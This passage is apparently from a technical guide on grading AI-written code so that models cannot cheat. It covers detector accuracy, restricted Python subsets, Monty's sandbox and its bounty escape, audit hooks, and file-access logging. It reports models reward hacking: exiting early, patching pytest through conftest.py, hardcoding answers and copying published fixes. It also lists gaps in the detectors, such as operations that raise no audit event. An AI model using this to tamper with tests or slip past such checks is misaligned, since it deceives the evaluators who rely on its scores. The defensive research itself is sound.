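| Finds nothing | Pass | Pass | A correct solution, or hardcoded answers | No |

The detector keeps the rule from counting honest submissions that fail the strict evaluator for an unrelated reason, such as a helper file that doesn't load in the separate process. The ordinary evaluation excludes attempts that earned nothing, and the strict evaluation excludes correct solutions that happen to contain suspicious code.

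To check the rule, the researchers read 200 confirmed submissions that ended the process early and 200 that used `conftest.py`. All 400 were real cheats, so probably at most about 1 percent of the labels for these two methods are false. The researchers didn't check submissions that used objects that compare equal to everything, or submissions that the rule had left out.

The rule misses some cheating. Two of the models in the study learned to hardcode the answers to the tests, and these hardcoded submissions pass both evaluators because they return the expected values and contain none of the three methods. The rule also counts only successful cheating, so it excludes a submission that tries to manipulate pytest but would have passed anyway.

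The fourth row of the table can help find gaps in the detector. If many submissions pass the ordinary evaluator and fail the strict one without triggering the detector, the list of methods is probably incomplete. In one of the study's training experiments, the known methods accounted for most of the difference between the two pass rates. This may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers had first trained those models on documents about the test environment.

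A strict evaluator was also easy to build because the tasks were programming-contest problems in which one function takes a string and returns a string, with at most ten tests each. A library with thousands of tests that use fixtures and check many kinds of objects would be much harder to test without pytest.

### Why most alarms can be false

When cheating is rare, even a fairly accurate check can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a grader receives 1,000 patches, 20 of which tamper with the tests, and the check detects all 20. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags one of the 980 honest patches:

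| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | about 10 | 33% |
| 5% | 20 | 49 | 71% |

At the higher rate, the check is right about 95 percent of the honest patches, yet someone who investigates an alarm will usually find nothing wrong. In general, if *b* is the share of patches that tamper, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

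```
      b × r
-------------------
b × r + (1 - b) × f
```

With the numbers above, most alarms are true only if the false-positive rate is below about 2 percent. Lower recall increases the share of alarms that are false. If the check detected only ten of the 20 tampering patches, about half of the alarms would be false at a 1 percent false-positive rate, and 83 percent at a 5 percent rate.

A second, independent test can rule out most false positives. Suppose all 69 flagged patches in the second row pass the ordinary tests, and a strict evaluator wrongly fails 4 percent of honest patches. It would fail about two of the 49 honest ones. It would also fail all 20 tampering patches if they had passed only because of the tampering. Of the roughly 22 patches it failed, 20 would therefore involve tampering.

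The calculation spreads false alarms evenly over the honest patches, but a flaw in a checker can affect many similar programs at once. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes 29 static checks on control programs written by a language model, including checks for imports, file access, `exec()` and `eval()`. In the best of one set of runs, the model revised its program repeatedly, and security warnings appeared from the seventh version onwards because one check didn't recognise names defined in nested helper functions.

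Results from a real training project were similar to the second row of the table, or worse. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) searched the records of a small coding agent's work for suspicious patterns, such as looking at earlier commits or editing test files. The patterns flagged 21.3 percent of the records. Three language models then judged the flagged records by majority vote and confirmed 2.5 percent as attempts to cheat. The paper gives rates of 2 to 3 percent for each round of training, which suggests that both percentages refer to all the records. If so, about 88 percent of the flags were false. This is not surprising, because programmers often look at earlier commits to understand a bug and edit tests when they change a program.

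None of the confirmed attempts succeeded. If a patch overwrote the tests, for example, the grader restored the originals before running them. A false alarm therefore only used up the time the models needed to review it.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) also uses pattern matches as leads. Its agents had to rebuild a program from scratch without copying the original, and the patterns included the original's copyright notice and file names. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged every run, given the task's rules, a list of the submitted files and any matches. This requires more reviews than checking only the flagged runs, but it also covers runs that match no pattern.

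Model reviewers make mistakes too. When Hu and colleagues used models to accept or reject submissions, most of the models accepted more cheats if they could see that a submission had passed the ordinary tests, so it is probably better to hide the test result. Even the models that accepted almost no cheats rejected some genuine solutions.

The share of cheating can also be far higher than 2 percent. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at bug-fixing tasks from public repositories. An AI agent read the full record of each attempt without seeing whether it had passed, and concluded that the model had found the published fix on the web in 57 percent of the attempts and had taken it from the repository's history in another 9 percent.

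Cheating was so common that false alarms would hardly matter, but a syntax check would have missed nearly all of these cases. The model had usually copied the published fix almost word for word, so its patch looked like the library developers' own work.

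## Restricted subsets of Python

A restricted subset of Python leaves out or limits the constructs that a static analysis tool can't resolve. If the subset excludes `exec()`, any program that calls it is invalid, so nobody has to decide whether the call matters, as they would if a syntax check had only flagged it.

Take the plugin loader that builds a module's name from a string. In a subset, a programmer might have to write it like this:

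```python
import plugins.csv
import plugins.json

EXPORTERS = {"csv": plugins.csv.export, "json": plugins.json.export}

def export(name, rows):
    return EXPORTERS[name](rows)
```

Suppose programs in this subset can import modules only by their literal names, can't assign to another module's attributes, and can't change global variables or their contents after loading. The call in the last line then has two possible targets, whatever string `name` holds. The tool can report exactly two edges, and if neither plugin leads to `tests/test_total.py`, it can prove that this call never reaches the test file.

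The price is that nobody can add an export format just by putting a file into `plugins/`. Someone has to edit this module too.

A subset's rules are useful only if a program can't get around them. A subset that bans `importlib.import_module()` but allows `exec()` still lets a program import a module by a computed name. Designers enforce the rules with a checker that examines the program before it runs, a compiler that rejects code that breaks them, or a separate interpreter that lacks the forbidden operations.

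### RPython restricts the program after loading

RPython is the subset in which the developers of PyPy, an alternative Python interpreter, write the interpreter itself. RPython's documentation explains that static analysis can prove almost nothing about types in ordinary Python. The subset's main restriction is that a variable may hold values of only one type at each point in the program. This function breaks the rule:

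```python
def price_of(code):
    if code in PRICES:
        price = PRICES[code]      # an integer
    else:
        price = "unknown"         # a string
    return price
```

After the `if`, `price` may be an integer or a string, so the compiler rejects the function. Using `None` for an unknown price doesn't help, because RPython can't mix `None` with integers either, as the worked examples in *Flow Control* show. The function could raise an exception instead.

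Objects of different classes can share a variable if the classes have a common base class. If `Csv` and `Text` both inherit from `Writer`, a call to `writer.write()` can reach only the methods of `Writer` and its subclasses, so a tool doesn't have to consider every `write()` method in the project.

RPython permits almost anything while a program loads. *The Architecture of Open Source Applications*, a book about the design of well-known programs, describes how the translator first loads the program into its own process with ordinary imports. The program may also do extra initialisation, according to PyPy's *Translation*, an early description of how the translator works. Only what is in memory after these steps has to be static enough to analyse.

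The translator therefore works on finished functions. For a function that returns `3*n+2`, it steps through the compiled code and records a multiplication and an addition without carrying them out. If a loop with `exec()` created `get_name()` and `get_price()` during loading, the translator would find two ordinary functions and wouldn't need to reconstruct the strings passed to `exec()`.

This works well for developers who want their program to compile, but it is dangerous for grading. Loading a submission runs its top-level code in the same process as the translator, which is an ordinary Python program, so the submission could replace part of the translator before the analysis begins. A grader would also have to restrict the loading stage, which RPython leaves unrestricted.

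RPython also excludes a lot of ordinary Python code. Programs can't create functions after loading, and the tutorial Building an Interpreter with RPython warns that a list can't hold both integers and instances of a program's own classes. The documentation gives only a rough list of restrictions and defines RPython exactly as "everything that our translation toolchain can accept", so it is hard to tell in advance whether a program qualifies.

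### Dynamic features after start-up

RPython's design assumes that programs do their dynamic work early. Holkner and Harland (2009), in *Evaluating the dynamic behaviour of Python applications*, tested this on 24 mature open-source programs, including arcade games, graphical applications and batch programs. They found that most dynamic activity happened during start-up, but that later activity was too common to ignore.

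A lecture by Bart (2015), *Evaluating the Dynamic Behavior of Python Applications*, describes how Holkner and Harland chose and traced programs. They began with about 4,500 packages in Python's public index. About 1,000 were stable, 50 of those were for Linux end users, and 24 of those could run on their own. A tracing function examined the bytecode instructions as each program ran and recorded dynamic operations before and after start-up. The tracing slowed the programs down and interfered with the games' clocks.

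This table gives the number of programs that used each feature at least once after start-up:

| Feature | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Change an attribute to or from `None` | 23 | 96% |
| Add an attribute to an object | 22 | 92% |
| `getattr()` | 21 | 88% |
| Change an attribute's type | 15 | 63% |
| `setattr()` | 13 | 54% |
| `globals()` | 6 | 25% |
| `eval()` | 5 | 21% |
| `exec` | 4 | 17% |
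| `locals()` | 4 | 17% |
| Change an attribute to a more general type | 4 | 17% |
| Delete an attribute | 3 | 13% |
| `delattr()`, `execfile()` or `reload()` | 0 | 0% |

A subset that banned `getattr()` after start-up would exclude nearly all of these 24 programs, while one that banned only `eval()` would exclude about a fifth. The sample is so small that, even if it were random, the true share for `eval()` could be anywhere from about 7 to 42 percent.

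The counts also don't distinguish a program that calls `getattr()` once from one that depends on it. About 70 percent of the programs were less dynamic after start-up than during it. Bart points out that some of the later activity came from the standard library or from programs that postponed part of their initialisation.

Holkner and Harland concluded that two programs could not easily do without their dynamic features. One, gnofract4d, generates C code while it runs, and the other, `torus.py`, loads modules only when it needs them. Bart disagrees about `torus.py`. A developer could probably list its modules in advance, much as the exporter example lists its plugins.

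Bart also reproduces older counts for seven bodies of Python code, in which `exec`, `eval`, `execfile` and `__import__` appeared on at most 0.2 percent of lines. Rare lines can still run often; one program called `eval` 831 times during a recorded run. A grader can therefore infer little from a low count in the source code about how much of a program's behaviour depends on such lines.

Type restrictions can exclude ordinary code too. *Measuring Polymorphism in Python Programs* argues that banning variables that hold values of several types is too restrictive, because it rules out calls where the method that runs depends on the object's class. It also notes that few studies have measured such polymorphism, so designers of subsets often rely on assumptions about how people write Python.

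### Strict modules and enforced types at Instagram

Instagram's developers wanted a subset that they could introduce one module at a time. *Python at Scale* (Meyer, 2019) describes their server as a single Python program of several million lines, with hundreds of changes each day. The server started slowly, imports had unexpected side effects, and code could change shared modules and classes at run time.

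This common way to connect a web address to a function has an import side effect:

```python
from shopweb import route

@route("/orders")
def list_orders():
    return "..."
```

When Python imports this file, it calls `route()`, which adds `list_orders()` to a table in `shopweb`. A program that imports the file only to use another function in it also gets a new web page.

Cinder, Instagram's version of the Python interpreter, lets developers mark a module as strict. An analyser checks that the module's top-level code has no effects outside the module, and the module's attributes can't change after it loads. A tool can then resolve a call to one of the module's functions without searching the rest of the project for assignments that might replace that function.

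The `route()` example would need a different design, such as a central list of pages. Plugin registries that fill up during imports would also need to be redesigned. Tests can't monkeypatch a strict module unless the developers make an exception for them.

The import check covers only code that runs during loading. `total()` could still call `exec()` or open `tests/expected.json` when a test calls it. A grader might get more protection from making its own modules strict, since a submission then couldn't replace their functions by ordinary assignment. But if `conftest.py` were strict and Python's `time` module were not, a submission could still affect the test timer by replacing `time.time`.

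Instagram's engineers also developed Static Python, which restricts types. An analysis can't rely on ordinary type annotations because Python doesn't enforce them. LWN, a news site about free software, gives the example of a function `add()` that declares two integer parameters but also accepts two strings and joins them.

Static Python mixes typed and untyped code, which is called gradual typing, and checks values that untyped code passes to typed code. *Gradual Soundness* (Lu, Greenman and colleagues, 2022) describes it as sound, fast and reasonably expressive. "Sound" here means that programs can't violate the declared types, which doesn't guarantee that a tool can find every dependence.

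Reliable types help a tool find dependences. If Static Python guarantees that `writer` holds a `Writer`, the tool can limit the possible targets of `writer.write()` to the `write` methods of that class and its subclasses. But the type of `path`, a string, doesn't identify the file that `open(path)` will open. A submitter could also avoid the guarantees by leaving code untyped, so a grader would have to require the annotations.

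### Starlark leaves out `while` and computed imports

Starlark looks like Python but is a separate language. Google developed it for the configuration files of its build tool, Bazel, where many people write small programs that must give the same result on every machine.

A Starlark file gets functions from another file with a `load` statement:

```python
load("//shop:prices.bzl", "price_of")
```

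In Starlark, the file and the names that a `load` statement imports must be given as literal strings, and there is no `eval()` or `exec()`. A tool can therefore build the complete import graph from the source text. When a file finishes loading, Starlark freezes its global values, including the contents of lists and dictionaries, so other files can't change them.

By default, Starlark also has no `while` loops or recursion. Every loop goes through a finite sequence, so every program eventually stops, though it may take a very long time. This rules out the program that searched for an odd perfect number before importing a test file.

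Starlark has no classes, so a submission can't return an object with its own `==` method. It can read a file only through a function that the surrounding application provides. If a grader provides no such function, the submission can't read `tests/expected.json`, and proving this doesn't require tracing its strings.

Finding the exact call graph of a Starlark program still requires the kind of tracking that PyCG does, because programs can store functions in variables and pass them to other functions. Starlark also has `getattr()`, but it can reach much less than in Python because Starlark has no classes or replaceable modules.

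Starlark suits short calculations and configuration rules. It is a poor choice for testing whether a model can write Python, because a correct solution that uses a class, a `while` loop or a recursive tree search would fail.

### Why sandboxes inside CPython failed

Another approach is to keep CPython, the standard interpreter, and block dangerous operations. Early versions of Python had a module for this. O'Reilly's *Restricted Execution* described it as an easy way to restrict untrusted code, partly by controlling which built-in functions the code could use. Python's developers later disabled the module because it had security holes that they could not readily fix.

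*PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the proposal that introduced audit hooks, says that every past attempt to sandbox CPython had failed. A sandbox must withhold some functions from restricted code, but Python itself still needs them. For example, removing the ability to compile strings would also prevent Python from importing source files. If the sandbox only hides the compiler, restricted code has too many indirect ways to reach it. Dower adds that there is no general way to decide whether an operation is safe.

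*Python Security* similarly concludes that Python has no internal boundary between trusted and untrusted code, so someone who can run arbitrary Python gets essentially all of the process's access. The guide recommends putting the whole interpreter inside a sandbox.

RestrictedPython, a package from the developers of the web application server Zope, goes further than hiding built-ins. It checks a program's syntax tree and rewrites parts of it before CPython runs the result. For instance, it turns `order.total` into roughly

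```python
_getattr_(order, "total")
```

where `_getattr_` is a function that the host application supplies. That function can refuse access to particular objects or attributes. RestrictedPython also rejects attribute names that begin with an underscore, which rules out direct use of many of Python's internals.

The guard receives the name of the requested attribute at run time, so static analysis doesn't have to predict it. But the host has to supply guards that cover every route to an object, and the objects behind them are still ordinary CPython objects. In 2023, the maintainers fixed a flaw that let restricted code reach its own stack frame through a generator, and from there the frames of unrestricted code. The guards had not covered this link between a function and its caller, which static tools also miss.

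A separate interpreter avoids part of Dower's problem because it can use a compiler internally without giving restricted programs any route to CPython's compiler or objects. Its developers can start with no file access and add only what they need. However, a bug in the interpreter can still undo all the restrictions.

### Monty, an interpreter for model-written code

Monty, which the software company Pydantic released in early 2026, is an interpreter of this kind. It runs short programs that AI agents write, for example to call a few tools and combine the results. Hopper (2026) describes Monty in *Pydantic Monty* as an alternative to trusting such code completely or starting a container to run it.

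Pydantic wrote the Monty interpreter in Rust, a language designed to prevent common memory errors. Monty has its own bytecode and runs programs without CPython. According to Pydantic's *Monty*, an application can get a new sandbox in 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 195 milliseconds for a local Docker container. The comparison somewhat favours Monty, because its sandbox comes from a pool the application has already started, whereas the container starts from scratch.

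Pydantic's *Limitations* lists the Python features that Monty supports, including functions, simple classes, exceptions, comprehensions, `with` statements and `async` code. About 30 standard modules are at least partly available, including `json`, `re`, `math` and `itertools`. Monty rejects decorators on methods, generator functions, metaclasses and `del` before running any code. It has no third-party packages.

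For the mechanisms that hide dependences, the position is mixed:

| Mechanism | In Monty |
|---|---|
| `eval()` and `exec()` | Available, but only for source text |
| `compile()`, `globals()` and `__import__()` | Unavailable |
| Custom `==` methods | Available |
| Custom `<` methods | Unavailable |
| Properties defined with `@property` | Unavailable |
| Custom `__getattr__` methods | Ignored |
| Attributes of functions, such as `__name__` | Unavailable |
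| The `inspect` and `traceback` modules | Unavailable |
| Opening a file | Only if the host application allows it |

Monty programs are therefore not necessarily easy to analyse. A call graph can still have a gap at an `exec()` call, for instance. But the grader can limit which files the program can open even if it can't determine the call graph.

Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that when a program calls `open()`, the interpreter pauses and gives the host a description of the request instead of opening the file. A component outside the interpreter then decides how to respond. The host can mount a directory, which makes its files available under a virtual path such as `/data`. Neither `..` nor a symbolic link can lead out of that directory, which solves the problem that made path prefixes unreliable. For example, `/data/../tests/expected.json` can't lead to a real file outside the mount.

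The grader still has to choose carefully what to mount. If it mounts the whole example repository, a submission can read `tests/expected.json` with a plain `open()` call. If the host supplies a function that reads any path it receives, the submission can use it to read the host's files. Pydantic guarantees only that a program can't reach anything the host hasn't provided.

If the grader runs both the test and `total()` in Monty, a returned object's custom `==` method can still determine whether the answer passes. It is safer for the grader to keep the test in CPython, send each order to Monty and accept only plain numbers or strings in return, because the comparison then runs no submitted code.

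The subset has changed quickly. *Monty Engine*, which describes an earlier version, lists classes as coming soon and `open()`, `eval()` and `exec()` as unavailable. Pydantic has since added all of them. Anyone whose grader relies on a feature being absent should therefore pin the interpreter version and repeat the grader's checks before upgrading.

### How researchers broke out of Monty

In April 2026, Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could escape from Monty and read a secret on its server. Someone succeeded in less than 48 hours. *Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026) reports that the event drew 65 bounty submissions and about 1.5 million requests from roughly 650 internet addresses.

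The successful attack combined two bugs to run code outside the sandbox. Monty's memory cleanup could discard an object that the program was still using, and a small part of the Rust code that the compiler could not check for memory safety relied on this never happening. A second researcher found a weakness in the virtual file system, but it was not enough to read the secret. Pydantic fixed both problems.

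The restrictions were sound as a design, but the implementation contained a memory error. This differs from the failure Dower describes, in which an attacker finds a hidden route to a function that CPython needs for its own work. Examining the submission's imports and calls would not have shown that it depended on the secret, because the language offered no operation for reading it.

Hewitt says a new audit gave Pydantic confidence that no further memory-safety flaws remained. Colvin (2026) is more cautious in *Hack Monty 2*, noting that even 1.5 million requests don't cover every possible attack. Many requests may test the same idea, so their number is weak evidence of which parts of the interpreter anyone examined.

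Pydantic followed up with a $10,000 bounty in May and a third challenge by August. The third, described in Pydantic's *Hack Monty*, runs each session in a remote worker with no second sandbox around the interpreter. The interpreter's release page, *monty 0.0.21*, still labels the project experimental and "not ready for prime time".

A second layer of isolation can limit the damage from such bugs. In *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison (2026) ran Monty inside WebAssembly, a format for running programs in a confined environment, so an attacker would have to escape from both. If the expected answers aren't on the machine that runs the submission, even a complete escape doesn't expose them.

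### Which grading tasks fit a subset

Programming-contest problems like those of Hu and colleagues are well suited to a restricted subset, because the solution is a single function that turns one string into another. A grader can run this function in Monty and keep the tests and answers in another process, so the submission can't patch the test framework, search the test's frames or open an answer file. The submission can still contain hardcoded answers, since every useful subset allows `if` statements and literals.

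Even solutions to simple problems can need features that a subset lacks. Contest solutions often use Python's `heapq` module to keep items in order of priority, but `heapq` isn't on Monty's list of modules. A solution might also define `<` for its own class, or use `yield` to produce values one at a time. If 150 of 1,000 correct solutions need such a feature, grading them in the subset lowers the measured pass rate by 15 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the task.

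Telling the model about the restrictions can recover many of these solutions. When Monty rejects a generator function before running the program, the grader can return the error and let the model rewrite the code. *pydantic-monty investigation* (Willison, 2026) reports that unsupported features generally fail with a clear error.

There are exceptions. This class lets a program test whether a basket is empty:

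```python
class Basket:
    def __init__(self, items):
        self.items = items

    def __bool__(self):
        return len(self.items) > 0
```

In CPython, `if basket:` calls `__bool__()` and skips the block if the basket is empty. Monty ignores the method and treats every basket as true, so a correct solution could return a wrong answer without an error message. To detect such cases, a grader could rerun a sample of failed solutions in an isolated copy of CPython.

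Subsets also suit small data transformations, pricing rules and scripts that call a fixed set of tools. The task's designer can choose the inputs, provide the few functions the program needs, and state the restrictions in the instructions. Subsets are harder to use for tasks that ask for idiomatic Python, because the restrictions change what counts as a good answer.

Restricted subsets are poorly suited to patches to existing libraries. The performance tasks of Ma and colleagues involve NumPy and pandas, which contain compiled code and depend on other packages. Monty can't import either library, and translating them to RPython or Starlark would mean rewriting most of the code. Even if that were possible, a speedup in another interpreter would not show that the patch makes the library faster in CPython.

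A grader could apply the restrictions only to the lines a patch adds, but those lines could still call existing helper functions, as with the syntax check for stack inspection. If the shop's library already has a function `run_formula(text)` that passes its argument to `eval()`, a patch can use it to do anything `eval()` allows. To prove that the patch can't reach a grader file, a tool would need to account for all the library code the patch can call, including the compiled parts.

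## Runtime hooks, file-access records and separate grading processes

A grader can run a patched copy of a library such as NumPy, even if the library doesn't fit a restricted subset of Python, and record which files it opens and which modules it loads. The grader then doesn't have to work out file paths from the source code, which is one of the hardest parts of static analysis, because a program has already computed the path by the time it opens a file. CPython has had a built-in way to record both since version 3.8.

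### How Python reports an operation to a hook

An audit hook is a function that Python calls just before certain operations. This one prints the path of each file that a program opens:

```python
import sys

def hook(event, args):
    if event == "open":
        print("opening", args[0])

sys.addaudithook(hook)
```

Suppose the program later calls `open("data/prices.json")`:

1. The interpreter's code for opening files raises an event called `open`. The event's arguments are the path, the mode (such as reading or writing) and some flags.
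2. Python calls each hook with the event's name and arguments, in the order in which the program added the hooks.
3. If every hook returns normally, Python opens the file. If a hook raises an exception, Python skips the remaining hooks and doesn't open the file. A hook can also end the whole process.

Dower, who designed the mechanism, recommended raising events at the lowest possible level of the interpreter. The hook therefore receives the same event even if a program calls `open` under another name or through a library written in Python. Because the event comes before the operation, a log can include files that did not exist.

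Python's *Audit events table* lists all the events. These six matter most for finding hidden dependences:

| Event | Arguments | When Python raises it |
|---|---|---|
| `import` | Module name, file name and three search settings, including `sys.path` | It starts to load a module that isn't in the cache |
| `open` | Path, mode, flags | It is about to open a file |
| `compile` | Source, file name | It turns text or a syntax tree into code |
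| `exec` | Code object | It runs a code object for `exec()`, `eval()` or an import |
| `object.__setattr__` | Object, attribute name, new value | A program changes one of certain special attributes |
| `sys._getframe` | Frame | A program asks for a frame |

If a program passes a string to `eval()`, the `compile` audit event contains the whole string, however the program built it. Most `compile` events are harmless, though, because Python also raises them for ordinary imports and for the methods that `dataclasses` generates. Ordinary function calls raise no audit event, so an audit log can't replace a call graph.

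Raising events has little effect on speed. Dower ran Python's benchmark suite with the events in place but no hooks, and most programs ran at most 1.05 times faster or slower than before. He did not measure the slowdown with hooks, which depends on what each hook does.

### Hooks set from C and hooks set from Python

Python has no function for removing a hook, which the code under observation could otherwise call. Python frees the hooks when it shuts down, and it sends them an event for this too.

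A program can add a hook from Python, as above, or from C. *Auditing hooks and security transparency for CPython* (Dower and Heimes, 2019) compares the two. Python hooks are easy to write but slow, and each one covers only the interpreter that added it, though a process can contain several interpreters. C hooks are faster and harder to bypass, and they cover every interpreter in the process. They can also be added before Python starts, but this requires a custom build of Python.

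How a hook is added matters for grading because malicious code can easily disable or bypass one added from Python, according to Python's *sys* documentation. Hooks used for security should therefore be added from C, before the interpreter starts. The same page recommends removing or closely watching modules such as `ctypes`, which let a program change arbitrary memory.

A grader that uses a Python hook should at least install it before loading any submitted code. Adding a hook raises an event, and an existing hook can block the new one by raising an error in response. Python suppresses some of these errors, so the grader's hook might fail to install without any error being reported.

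Even a hook written in C is meant for observing operations rather than blocking them. Heimes approved Dower's proposal on behalf of Python's developers, and the two sum up their talk by saying that hooks "provide transparency, not security". They advise logging nearly every event and not filtering the log too early. Blocking operations with a hook would amount to building a sandbox inside CPython, which Dower considers a failed approach.

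### Events that were missing at first

Python's developers have added events where they found gaps. Until recently, `importlib.import_module()` did not raise the `import` event, although the `import` statement and `__import__()` did. A log of `import` events would therefore have missed the plugin loaders that static tools struggle with. Lisa Roach added the event in September 2025 in *gh-138310*, according to *Commit graph*, a list of changes to the interpreter. In versions without the change, a hook can still find most plugins through the `open` events for their files.

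The `import` event also doesn't show which file Python will load, because Python raises it before searching for the module. In May 2024, Dower proposed a second event, `import/module`, to report the result of the search (writing as zooba, 2024, *New GitHub issue #119402 from zooba*). The events table for Python 3.14 doesn't list `import/module`.

An earlier change added events for C functions called through `ctypes`, for files that Python's `readline` module reads or writes, and for a low-level way to start other programs. Unlike the Python 3.11 table, the 3.14 table also includes events for starting a thread and for running a script inside another Python process.

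Some gaps in audit coverage last for years before anyone reports them. Python normally reads code files through `io.open_code()`, which lets a security tool check them first. In March 2026, Python Software Foundation's *PSF-2026-9* (2026) reported that one of Python's loaders for compiled files did not use this function, so it never raised the matching audit event. Python's security announcement rated the flaw medium severity.

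New language features can also change how to interpret a log. Python 3.15 can delay an import until the program first uses the module. Python then opens the module's file, perhaps while running a function unrelated to the `import` statement.

### A log of the example test

Take the version of the example repository in which the fixture `cases` in `conftest.py` loads the expected answers. Suppose `solution.py` looks up prices in a different file for each region:

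```python
import json

def load_table(name):
    with open("data/" + name + ".json") as f:
        return json.load(f)

def total(order):
    prices = load_table("prices_" + order["region"])
    return sum(prices[item] for item in order["items"])
```

A static tool can determine that the path begins with `data/prices_`, but not which region follows. Now suppose a hook records each event together with the nearest function from the repository on the call stack. For one order from the north, the log might look like this, with shortened paths and without the events from libraries and caches:

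```
1  open     tests/conftest.py         (pytest)
2  open     tests/test_total.py       (pytest)
3  import   solution                  test_total.py, top level
4  open     solution.py               test_total.py, top level
5  compile  text of solution.py       test_total.py, top level
6  exec     code of solution.py       test_total.py, top level
7  open     tests/expected.json       conftest.py, cases
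8  open     data/prices_north.json    solution.py, load_table
```

Line 8 contains the complete path but doesn't show how the program built it. Lines 1 and 7 show dependences that a static tool would find only with a model of pytest. The log has no entry for the `import json` in `solution.py`, because `conftest.py` had already loaded `json`. The `timer` fixture left no entry either, because `time.time()` raises no event.

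The log contains each path as the program passed it to `open()`, so the grader has to resolve relative paths from the working directory at the time of the call. If the program passed an open file's descriptor instead of a path, the event contains only that number.

### Deciding who opened a file

Line 7 legitimately reads the expected answers. If 300 tests use the fixture and a submission also reads the file once, the log contains 301 openings of `tests/expected.json`. If each opening triggered an alarm, 300 of the 301 alarms would be false.

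The function next to each entry separates these cases only as long as the program is simple. Suppose the programmer moves the shared code into a helper, `read_json()`, which both `cases` and `load_table()` call. The nearest function is then `read_json()` in both lines. The hook has to record more of the stack:

```
pytest > cases > read_json > open
pytest > test_total > total > load_table > read_json > open
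```

A reasonable rule is to attribute an access to the submission if any function from `solution.py` is on the stack. This works here and would also work if the submission had replaced a function that the grader calls, because the replacement would be on the stack.

The rule can still be wrong in both directions. A test might pass `total()` a function that reads exchange rates from a file under `tests/`. When `total()` calls that function, submitted code is on the stack, but the test's author intended the access. Conversely, `solution.py` might call `os.chdir()` while it loads. The fixture would then look for `tests/expected.json` in a different directory, with only grader code on the stack. The log contains an `os.chdir` event, but somebody has to notice that it explains the later file access.

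File names on the stack aren't fully reliable either, since code compiled from a string can have any label as its file name.

A hook that reads the stack also has to avoid triggering itself. Getting a frame raises the `sys._getframe` event, and reading the frame's code object raises another, so a hook with no guard against this would call itself endlessly.

### What doesn't appear in the log

A log covers only the code that ran. If `total()` reads a second file for orders above 1,000 and no test includes such an order, the log won't list that file. This gap matters less for checking a particular score, because code that never ran during grading couldn't have affected it.

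Operations that run but raise no event are a greater problem. Several of the mechanisms that hide dependences from static tools belong to this group:

| Operation | Event |
|---|---|
| Running a string with `eval()` | `compile`, then `exec` |
| Getting a frame with `sys._getframe()` | `sys._getframe` |
| Following `f_back` or reading `f_locals` | None |
| Listing objects with `gc.get_objects()` | `gc.get_objects` |
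| Replacing a function's `__code__` | `object.__setattr__` |
| Replacing a function in a module, such as `time.time` | None |
| Replacing a method of a class | None |
| Putting an object into `sys.modules` | None |
| Comparing with a custom `==` method | None |

In the proposal, Dower acknowledges the gap for `sys.modules` and describes an event for changing any attribute of a class. However, the current interpreter reports changes to a class's name or parent classes, but not new or replaced methods.

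Python's audit events partly cover access to frames. A later change to Python added events for reading the frame of a traceback or a generator, so a log can show that a program obtained a frame, but not which variables it read there. Because logging libraries also request frames, a busy test run may produce thousands of these events.

The log can also miss files. A compiled library can open a file through the operating system without going through Python. If the program starts another program, the hook in the first process receives an event with the command but none for the files the new process opens. According to Heimes (2021), hooks may also miss events that happen very late in interpreter shutdown.

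All of this assumes the hook works as intended. A hook runs in the same process as the code it observes, and any records it has not yet written elsewhere are held in that process's memory, so hostile code could tamper with both. An empty log from a hostile submission is therefore much weaker evidence than one from an ordinary program.

### From file access to data flow

A submission can also open a file without using its contents to compute its result. For example, it might open every JSON file in the repository to check that it is valid, then discard the data. To find out whether an expected answer reached the value that `total()` returned, a grader can use dynamic taint tracking, which labels data from a marked source during a real run and copies the label to everything the program computes from that data.

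```python
stored = case["answer"]                       # labelled
rounded = round(stored, 2)                    # labelled
size = "large" if stored > 100 else "small"   # not labelled
```

The first two lines are straightforward. In the third, `size` depends on the stored answer only because it determined which of two constants the program chose. A tool that follows only computed values misses this dependence. A tool could instead label everything that depends on a labelled condition, but labels then spread quickly. After a single check such as `if stored > 100`, every value assigned in either branch would carry a label.

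Tools can carry the labels in several ways. One is to replace ordinary strings and numbers with objects that behave the same but also hold a label. This is easy to add, but code that checks for the exact type `int` may then behave differently. Another is to rewrite the program so that each operation also calls the analysis, as the dynamic analysis framework DynaPyt does with Python source code. A third is to modify the interpreter, which covers more operations, but developers then have to update their changes for new versions of Python.

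Compiled code is difficult for the first two methods. If `json.load()` passes the text to a parser written in C, the numbers it returns are new objects without labels, so the tool needs a rule for that function. A static tool needs such a rule too, but a dynamic tool works with the actual objects, so it doesn't have to guess which method ran or which string a program passed to `getattr()`. It can also follow a value that `total()` took from its caller's frame, if the label is attached to the value itself.

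The main drawback of taint tracking is that it slows the program, because it does extra work for every operation on data. Suppose a test run performs ten million operations and opens 2,000 files. If tracking adds one microsecond to each operation, the run takes ten seconds longer. Logging the files at 50 microseconds each adds only a tenth of a second. A grader might therefore track data only in submissions whose file log contains something suspicious. Like a hook, most taint trackers run in the same process as the program they observe, so they suit ordinary code better than hostile code.

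### File records from the operating system

The operating system can keep its own record of file access. On Linux, a program such as `strace` can list every file that a process and its children ask the system to open. The record includes files opened by compiled libraries and by programs in other languages, and the submission can't change it by altering Python objects.

`strace` stops the program at each system call it traces, which can slow down a program that opens many small files. Recording inside the operating system's kernel usually slows it less. A program that mostly does arithmetic makes few system calls, so neither method slows it much.

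These records lack context. Dower gives the example of a network monitor that reports a new connection point on a machine but can't show what led to it. In the example test, the operating system would record that one Python process opened both `tests/expected.json` and `data/prices_north.json`, but not that a fixture opened the first and the submission the second. It would record nothing when `total()` read the answers from its caller's frame, because they were already in memory.

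A grader can combine the two kinds of record by logging Python's audit events from outside the process that runs the submission. Dower and Heimes demonstrate this with SystemTap, a Linux tracing tool that can receive those events. Their output for a Python program that does nothing includes the events `cpython.run_command`, `compile` and `exec`, so the record uses Python's names for the operations.

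File-access records are much easier to interpret when the submission runs in its own process. If pytest runs in one process and `total()` in another, the grader can attribute every file access in the second process to the submission without examining the stack. The grader can also leave the answer file out of the submission's environment.

### Keeping the answers outside

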